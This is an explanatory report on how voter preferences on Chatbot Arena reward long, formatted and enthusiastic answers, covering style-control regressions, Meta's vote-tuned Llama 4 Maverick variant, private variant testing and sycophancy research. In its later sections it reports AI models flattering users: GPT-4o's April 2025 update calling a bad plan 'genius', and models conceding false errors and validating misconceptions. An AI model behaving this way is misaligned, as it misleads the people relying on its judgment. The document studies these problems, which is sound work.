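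The adjustment moved some models a long way. LMSYS reported ranks, which models can share, for all prompts and for hard prompts separately.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

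Both "mini" models fell sharply, so a good deal of their high rank had come from how they wrote. But ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first on both lists, so style did not fully explain the top of the ranking. The aspect of style that mattered most also differed between models. Claude 3 Opus rose only from 16th to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone, so its plain layout had probably lowered its rank more than its brevity had. A style coefficient is an average over all battles, and how far a model moves also depends on how unusual its own style is.

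At first Arena published the adjusted ranking beside the ordinary one. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025. The adjustment changes only the published ratings. Visitors still vote on answers with all their headings and bullet points, so a developer who trains on those votes without a similar correction can still reward a model for length and formatting.

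### Emoji and tone

In early 2025 Arena's staff noticed that newer models were becoming more expressive. That April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the style regression. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (excited and highly encouraging).

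| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |

The length coefficient is 0.2381, and e raised to that power is 1.27, so an answer that is longer by one standard deviation has about 27% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal models, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Huang and colleagues convert the coefficient into rating points by multiplying it by 400 and dividing by ln 10 (about 2.303), because the ratings use a base-10 curve and the style coefficients use base e. The result is about 41 points. This corresponds to one standard deviation in the proportional difference between the answers' lengths, not to each extra paragraph. If one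 standard deviation were a third, for example, it would correspond to an answer twice as long as its rival.

Cheerful answers did somewhat better than neutral ones, but the coefficient for a very positive tone was only about an eighth of the one for length. Emoji made almost no difference. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419, so enthusiastic answers did better partly because they were longer or more heavily formatted. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings under the full adjustment, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

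The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures are pooled across models, so a popular model that happens to write warmly would raise them even if nobody cared about warmth. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed if it won't.

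Chen and colleagues told Gemini to ignore what the user had written, so it could not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise. Warm congratulations on a good essay and on a terrible one would both count as very positive. The study therefore provides evidence that voters somewhat prefer a friendly manner, but little evidence about whether they reward sycophancy.

### Why a coefficient does not prove bias

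A positive length coefficient means that longer answers win more often than the two models' ratings would predict, but we can't infer the reason from the coefficient. If someone asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, a good answer may have to cover the usual rule, the exceptions and what to do next. A voter may prefer that answer to a one-line reply only because it is more complete, but the regression measures token count and attributes the preference to length. LMSYS made the same point about reasoning questions, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be correct.

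Style control can take away an advantage a model has earned. It can also correct by the wrong amount, because it treats every extra token alike. If voters reward useful detail and are indifferent to padding, the fitted coefficient will fall between the two effects. The adjustment will then remove only part of what a thorough model gained from its detail, and will mark down a padded one for length that never helped it. Even Singhal and colleagues, who were highly critical of length in tuning, accepted that longer answers can be a legitimate goal when the length makes them more informative.

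Other arenas have also estimated style effects, including a French one and a leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks its users to compare two answers, and adjusts for length, formatting and the time each answer took to load. Longer and more formatted answers won more often there too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Slower answers also won more often, even after the adjustments for length and formatting. Few people enjoy waiting, but Scale AI suggested that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression had left out something else they liked about slow models. The coefficient for length may likewise reflect something other than a preference for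 long answers.

On the Scale AI leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered without Markdown, so users saw plain text where rival models had headings and bold type. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. The lack of Markdown was partly due to how OpenAI had set up its API, and ChatGPT users might have seen the same model's answers formatted quite differently.

The style coefficients from LMSYS, Chen and colleagues, and Scale AI are based on ordinary votes, in which answer length is not controlled and longer answers may also contain more content. Showing voters the same content with and without the extra words or headings would separate the effect of style from that of content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it intended to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

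### Different tastes for writing and technical work

Voters' preferences also depend on the prompt. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studied Arena battles between Meta's Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama won about half of these battles even though its rivals did better on standard knowledge tests, and people had begun to suspect that voters liked its manner.

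VibeCheck looks for such differences automatically. GPT-4o reads a few pairs of answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two smaller models then judge which answer in each pair has more of each trait. They see each pair in both orders, and a judgment that changes with the order counts as a tie. A regression then tests whether the traits predict which model wrote an answer and which answer the voter chose. The traits predicted the model with 80% accuracy and the voter's choice with 61%. Guessing would get 50%, so manner evidently mattered, but it left most individual votes unexplained.

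Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier than its rivals', used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. All of these traits were associated with winning. Dunlap and colleagues also compared results by subject, using ten common traits they had chosen in advance. In writing and general chat, voters tended to choose answers with humour, emotional expression and plenty of detail. In science, mathematics and coding, those traits were associated with losing, and logical rigour mattered most. Llama won 57% of the writing battles but only 44% of the technical ones.

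The samples were fairly small, with about 550 writing battles and 700 technical ones, and involved only three models. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison has the same weakness as style control, because an accurate answer may seem more engaging simply because it is clear. They partly avoided this problem in a separate mathematics test by keeping only questions that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly, so accuracy could not decide the winner. GPT-4o won 76% of these comparisons, and excessive explanation of each step counted against Llama. The judges were AI models, so the result doesn't show what people would have chosen. It does show that more text is not always an advantage, even with judges often suspected of favouring it.

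If tastes differ this much by task, a single coefficient for all of Arena depends on what its visitors ask. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, about 26% of prompts involved coding and 12% creative writing, and the share of coding had been growing. The overall style coefficients nevertheless stayed fairly stable over time. Answers based on web search were different enough that in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard while it studied how style affects votes there.

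## Spring 2025: labs test many variants and publish the best

By early 2025, developers could read LMSYS's figures on which kinds of answers tended to win. That April, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a model it had tuned to please voters, but released a different model under almost the same name. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena. These events are the best-documented case of a developer using votes to compare versions of a model, though much of what happened inside Meta is still unknown.

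### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Maverick was the larger of the two that people could download. In the launch announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena.

That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site labeled it Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on Arena.

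Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the word "experimental". But Meta had not explained that the freely available model might score differently.

LMArena responded on 8 April by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, adding the public version to the site and promising to update its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised for human preference. By 12 April the public version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned against giving the ranking too much weight, because many scores were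 close together and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could get near the top of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He considered benchmarks like Arena easy to game and unrepresentative of what ordinary people do with Meta's products, so the company would pay more attention to what its own users said and did. This would still rely on human approval, from Meta's users instead of Arena's voters. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for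 different benchmarks.

### How the two versions wrote

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used the battles that LMArena released to compare the two models on the same prompts. The public Maverick answered the prompts that the Arena version had already answered, and an AI judge decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score for each trait is the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of it, minus the share in which the public version did, so scores run from −1 to 1.

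| Trait | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A score of 0.97 means the judge found the Arena version more verbose in at least 97 of every 100 pairs. The score measures how consistent the difference was but gives little indication of its size. A model that always wrote one extra paragraph could score the same as one that always wrote five. The Arena version was also slightly worse at following the format the user asked for.

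Voters' preferences were much weaker. In Arena battles from summer 2024, Findeis and colleagues measured a preference for more verbose answers of only 0.16 on the same scale. A developer who tunes for votes can evidently produce a model whose style is far more extreme than the average voter prefers. Similarly, the reward model in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment turned a slight preference for length into a strong one. But Meta has not published how it tuned the experimental Maverick, so we can't tell from this comparison which training step produced the style.

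It also does not show which of these traits won the votes. The experimental version fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone, so at least part of its success came from features they measured. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggested that people are easier to impress when they are only comparing answers than when they need one to fix a program. This would explain why a model could win battles and still annoy its users, but he did not test the idea.

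Meta's experiment shows that a developer can tune a model for votes and get a high rank. It is weaker evidence that the resulting style carries over to the assistants people use, because Meta released the plainer model.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Most of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this interest. The others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The project began in November 2024, when Cohere noticed that its open model Aya Expanse was appearing in few battles. While asking Arena's organisers about it, the researchers learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once.

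To find out how many, they ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025. It asked both models who they were, which should have kept the battle out of the ranking, and then voted for a tie. In 5,864 battles, it found 27 unreleased models that identified themselves as Meta's, ten as Google's, seven as Amazon's and one as the startup Reka's. A smaller search of Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images found another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

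These counts are approximate. Models' answers about who made them can be wrong, and the script found some whose answers named OpenAI or Google but which belonged to an LMArena research project. Another 14 never gave a usable answer. The search also coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had an unusual amount to test.

The researchers suspected that the practice was older. On 14 November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on Arena. A ChatGPT model replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained first place the next day with another Gemini model. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one.

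*The Leaderboard Illusion* called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and thought that only some developers had known they could submit several. Even with public rules, the policy could still mostly benefit companies that knew about it and had many models to test.

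### How much luck can add to a score

A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will usually publish a score that is too high. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus an error, which is positive for some variants and negative for others. The highest score is likely to include a positive error.

Suppose *N* variants are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the share of the curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. The chance that all *N* errors fall below *x* is then:

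P(best error < xσ) = Φ(x)^N

For 27 variants, this equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, so *x* is about 1.95. Half the time, then, the top-scoring variant will be overrated by more than 1.95 standard deviations. The average overrating is slightly higher, at 2.0, because luck occasionally raises the top score much further. For ten variants, the average is about 1.5.

To turn this into rating points, we need σ, which depends on the number of votes. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations on either side of the rating. Two small models that Cohere tested had intervals of roughly ±21 points, so their σ was about 11. In a leaderboard that Willison posted in April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,325 votes and an interval of about ±12, so its σ was about 6.

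| Equal variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | Points if σ = 11 | Points if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 13 |

LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while its detailed account gives about 50 for 20. Those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. If the scores differ only by luck, LMArena's estimate is more realistic. A larger spread makes sense only if the variants also differ in quality.

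The researchers also tried it on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. With a σ of 11, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But the researchers' complaint was that a developer could publish the higher score and hide the lower one, which would have let Cohere pass four rivals without improving its model.

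Luck of this size cannot explain Maverick's fall, so the two versions did perform differently with voters. On Willison's leaderboard from 17 April, the model listed fifth had 1392 points, 25 below the experimental Maverick's advertised score, and the public version ranked far below that model.

### When the variants really differ

Testing many variants can select for a writing style only if the variants write differently. If a developer tests 27 identical copies and publishes the best score, that score may be too high, but the assistant will write the same way whichever copy the developer releases.

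Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points and the measurement error has one of 9. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15. The best of 27 will appear about 30 points better than the average variant. The part of that lead that is real, on average, is the true variance divided by the total:

12² / (12² + 9²) = 0.64

About 19 of the 30 points will therefore survive when new people vote on the released model, and about 11 will disappear.

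The same reasoning gives the expected change in a writing habit. If the habit and the measured rating both vary normally across the variants, the chosen one will differ from the average variant by:

change in habit = c × r × s

Here *c* is the number from the table above, *r* is the correlation between the habit and the measured rating across variants, and *s* is the habit's standard deviation. With 27 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the winner will be about one standard deviation more heavily formatted than the average variant. With no correlation, formatting won't change on average, although any single choice could change it by chance. The formula is the covariance term of the Price equation when only one variant is carried forward.

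Fresh votes remove the luck from a variant's score, but the developer has still selected that variant for its appeal to voters. More votes during testing strengthen this selection, because the developer is less likely to be misled by a lucky score. In the example, eliminating all measurement error would raise the winner's real advantage from 19 points to 24. More accurate ratings would make Arena fairer, and also more useful for developing models that voters like.

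Cohere's other test was closer to what a developer would do. The company submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in its internal tests and each slightly better on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. Based on the confidence intervals, two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes these as the highest and lowest scores obtained. Even so, votes could easily decide between two finalists that a company's own tests could not separate. The researchers did not report how the two versions' answers differed in style.

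LMArena argued that any substantial gain has to come from a real improvement, and that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. That is a reasonable defence of the ratings, but whether it holds for style depends on what counts as better. If voters prefer more enthusiastic answers, a more enthusiastic variant is an improvement by Arena's measure, and its developer can rightly expect a higher score. LMArena and its critics were arguing about whether the scores were fair, and neither side measured whether the practice changed how released models write. Measuring that would require the answers and scores of all 27 Meta variants, including the unreleased ones.

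### Unequal shares of battles and data

Testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see every prompt Arena's users send to the model. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the battles involving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for any Reka model.

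A lab collects more prompts with each extra variant it tests. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed the claim that open models were neglected, putting their share at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. Most of that gap comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the critics' own estimate to 38.6%.

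Old prompts help developers predict new ones because people keep asking the same things. In about 197,000 short conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of training, but with different shares of examples from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether they had improved more generally.

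| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* highlights the win-rate increase as a 112% gain. LMArena objected that this was not a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions and no humans had voted on the answers. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlated 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

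The experiment supports the idea that training on Arena data can improve a model's results on a preference test, but it doesn't show which changes in the model's answers led to the improvement. The models may have learned to answer the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask, or to write in the style of the answers in the training examples. Earlier versions of GPT-4 favoured longer answers when they acted as judges, so longer answers may also account for some of the gain. Counting the words and headings in the three models' answers would have been a simple way to check for differences in length and formatting.

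The researchers also found that Arena removed a larger share of open models than proprietary ones. It had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, which can distort comparisons as prompts change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the order of all four changed when one was retired before the mix of tasks shifted.

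### What Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena adopted neither recommendation. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants, and the rules Arena published in April 2026 still do. Developers can also withdraw an unreleased model before testing is complete.

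Arena did more about lucky scores. In its reply to the researchers, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rules apply a "preliminary" label more widely, to any model the developer first tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. They require enough new votes but don't specify how many.

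Arena's changes on openness were mixed. It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. In its mid-2025 policy, it also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its 2026 rules, Arena mentions only "a fraction of the data", although it still says this is enough for an audit. It also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only publicly available models, so up to 80% could include a model that is still in testing.

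Meta advertised the rank of one version of Maverick but released another to the public. The rule that most directly addresses this covers models scored before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

This protects people who use the leaderboard to choose a model, but it may put more pressure on the style of the models that developers release. In 2025 Meta could get a high rank with an enthusiastic model and release a plainer one, whereas a developer that wants that rank now has to release the enthusiastic model.

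The April 2026 rules let developers choose a public model's system prompt. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence allowing this and doesn't state whether the practice has ended.

### Private testing in 2026

Developers now routinely test models privately before release, as Arena tells its visitors. Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests, according to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, part of Sacra's profile of the company. Arena's rules don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried for a release, or whether they chose the one voters liked best.

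Companies also test models anonymously elsewhere. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes how Alibaba's video model HappyHorse appeared without a company name on a voting site run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It reached first place, and a few days later Alibaba confirmed that the model was its own. Other companies have used OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. "Pony Alpha", which appeared there in February, was an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, and "Hunter Alpha", which appeared in March, came from Xiaomi.

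极客公园 sees these releases partly as marketing, because programmers who would ignore an unfamiliar company's new model will try a free, anonymous one and speculate about who made it. They also use it differently from Arena's voters. When another unidentified model, "Ox Alpha", arrived on OpenRouter in August, people connected it to coding agents and had it repair software. Long, cheerful answers do little to help a model in that kind of test if the program still doesn't run.

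## Training on user approval, and the 2025 update that flattered users

A model that learns from people's approval could learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users beyond what the facts support. Someone who asks an assistant whether an argument is sound, or whether they treated a friend badly, may prefer to hear that they are right. They also can't test the answer the way a programmer can by running a program. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of sycophancy learned this way in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI explained how an update that drew partly on user feedback had made ChatGPT flatter people.

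### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in four ways:

- They asked for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, and added that the user liked or disliked it. The comments became more positive or more negative to match.
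- They answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They asked factual questions and hinted at a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by as much as 27%.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the real poet when asked.

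To see whether human judgments encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, in which people had marked the better one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, and truth conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

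Sharma and colleagues also tested that conflict directly, with 266 misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. A sycophantic answer argued persuasively that the user was right, while other answers briefly corrected the user or explained the mistake in full. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the full explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

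People made the same comparison between sycophantic answers and full explanations, with five raters for each pair. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their errors came from finding a false argument convincing, not from enjoying praise. Users whose beliefs are at stake might choose the sycophantic answer more often, but this experiment did not measure that.

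It is less clear how much the reward model added to Claude 2's sycophancy. Biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during the stage of training that used it. Yet when Sharma and colleagues had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and used the same reward model to pick the best, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Sycophancy was also present before that stage began, and it remained afterward. They argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it.

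In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) have since looked for where the habit begins in 13 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five families of open models. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint from the later stages of training did. Those stages usually begin by training the model to imitate example answers, so the habit could start before any preference tuning. Preference tuning may then strengthen it or fail to remove it.

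### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, several times before April 2025, and sometimes openly relied on users' tastes. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it released a version in August 2024 that users "tend to prefer", though OpenAI could not say exactly how the answers differed. In January 2025 it made the model use more emoji, and in March it reported that early testers were seeing fewer emoji and less elaborate formatting.

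The next update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Willison collected one of the best-known results, in which GPT-4o told a Reddit user that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was "genius". OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. In the final stage of training, it uses several reward signals, which rate answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had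 been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user feedback. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, then:

advantage of the flattering answer = 0.5w − 0.2(1 − w)

With *w* at 0.2, the flattering answer's advantage is −0.06, so training favours the plain answer. With *w* at 0.3, the advantage is +0.01, so training favours flattery even though the main signal penalises it just as much. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its real weights.

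OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on what was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of teaching the company's models, and blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback. Only the second described an additional reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI may have already been using the ratings in another way, but it has not explained the difference. It also has not published a test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much the user-feedback signal contributed to the problem.

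Memory is another possible contributor. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a general effect. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, later tested several models with two weeks of real context from 38 users. The models tended to agree more with this context, and the largest increases came with user profiles stored in memory, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

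### Why the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model through its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

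OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model. Some felt that this one was "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a sycophancy test to its release process. It released the model on the strength of its metrics despite the testers' unease, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

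The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which is much the same thing the new signal had trained the model to produce. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, they will probably favor them in a trial too.

OpenAI spent the following two days watching how people used the model. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison published both prompts, which show that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording did not cause the flattery, though it had looked like an obvious cause.

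OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for users, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

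### User feedback is not a leaderboard

The signal OpenAI added came from people using ChatGPT, not from a public leaderboard, and the company did not mention Arena in either account of the incident. The incident is therefore good evidence that training on approval can make an assistant flatter its users, but it is not evidence that leaderboards do so. ChatGPT's users may share the tastes of Arena's voters, so a flattering model's high rank on Arena would not show which group had influenced its training.

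In terms of the Price equation, the new reward signal counts as biased transmission because it made the new version differ from the previous one. Selection happened when OpenAI released that version partly because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI then noticed the flattery and withdrew the version within days, as a breeder might, but the flattery was hard to miss. OpenAI's tests at the time would probably have let through a slight increase, and several such increases could have added up.

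### Flattery in advice, and in preference data

Testing for flattery is hard when a question has no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, approached the problem through the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. Their benchmark measures three behaviours by comparing a model with people who answered the same questions:

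score = share of the model's answers showing the behaviour − share of people's answers showing it

GPT-4o decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. Its decisions matched the majority view of three human judges at least 83% of the time.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, 11 models offered emotional validation in 72% of answers on average, while people did so in 22%. The models avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. Some of this difference may be politeness, since strangers on the internet can be unkind, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as ideal.

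Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole allow a stricter test, because members vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes in which members had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people. On average, the models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of disputes. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B, and was 40% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-5.

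These tests used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. On posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, it already offered validation 76 percentage points more often than people did, the highest figure of the 11 models. The April update therefore made an already very accommodating model worse. The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, so the scores may not match what people see in the apps, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) indicates.

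Cheng and colleagues then checked whether the same behaviours were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They compared answers to 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets, and 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had also studied.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
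|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoiding direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

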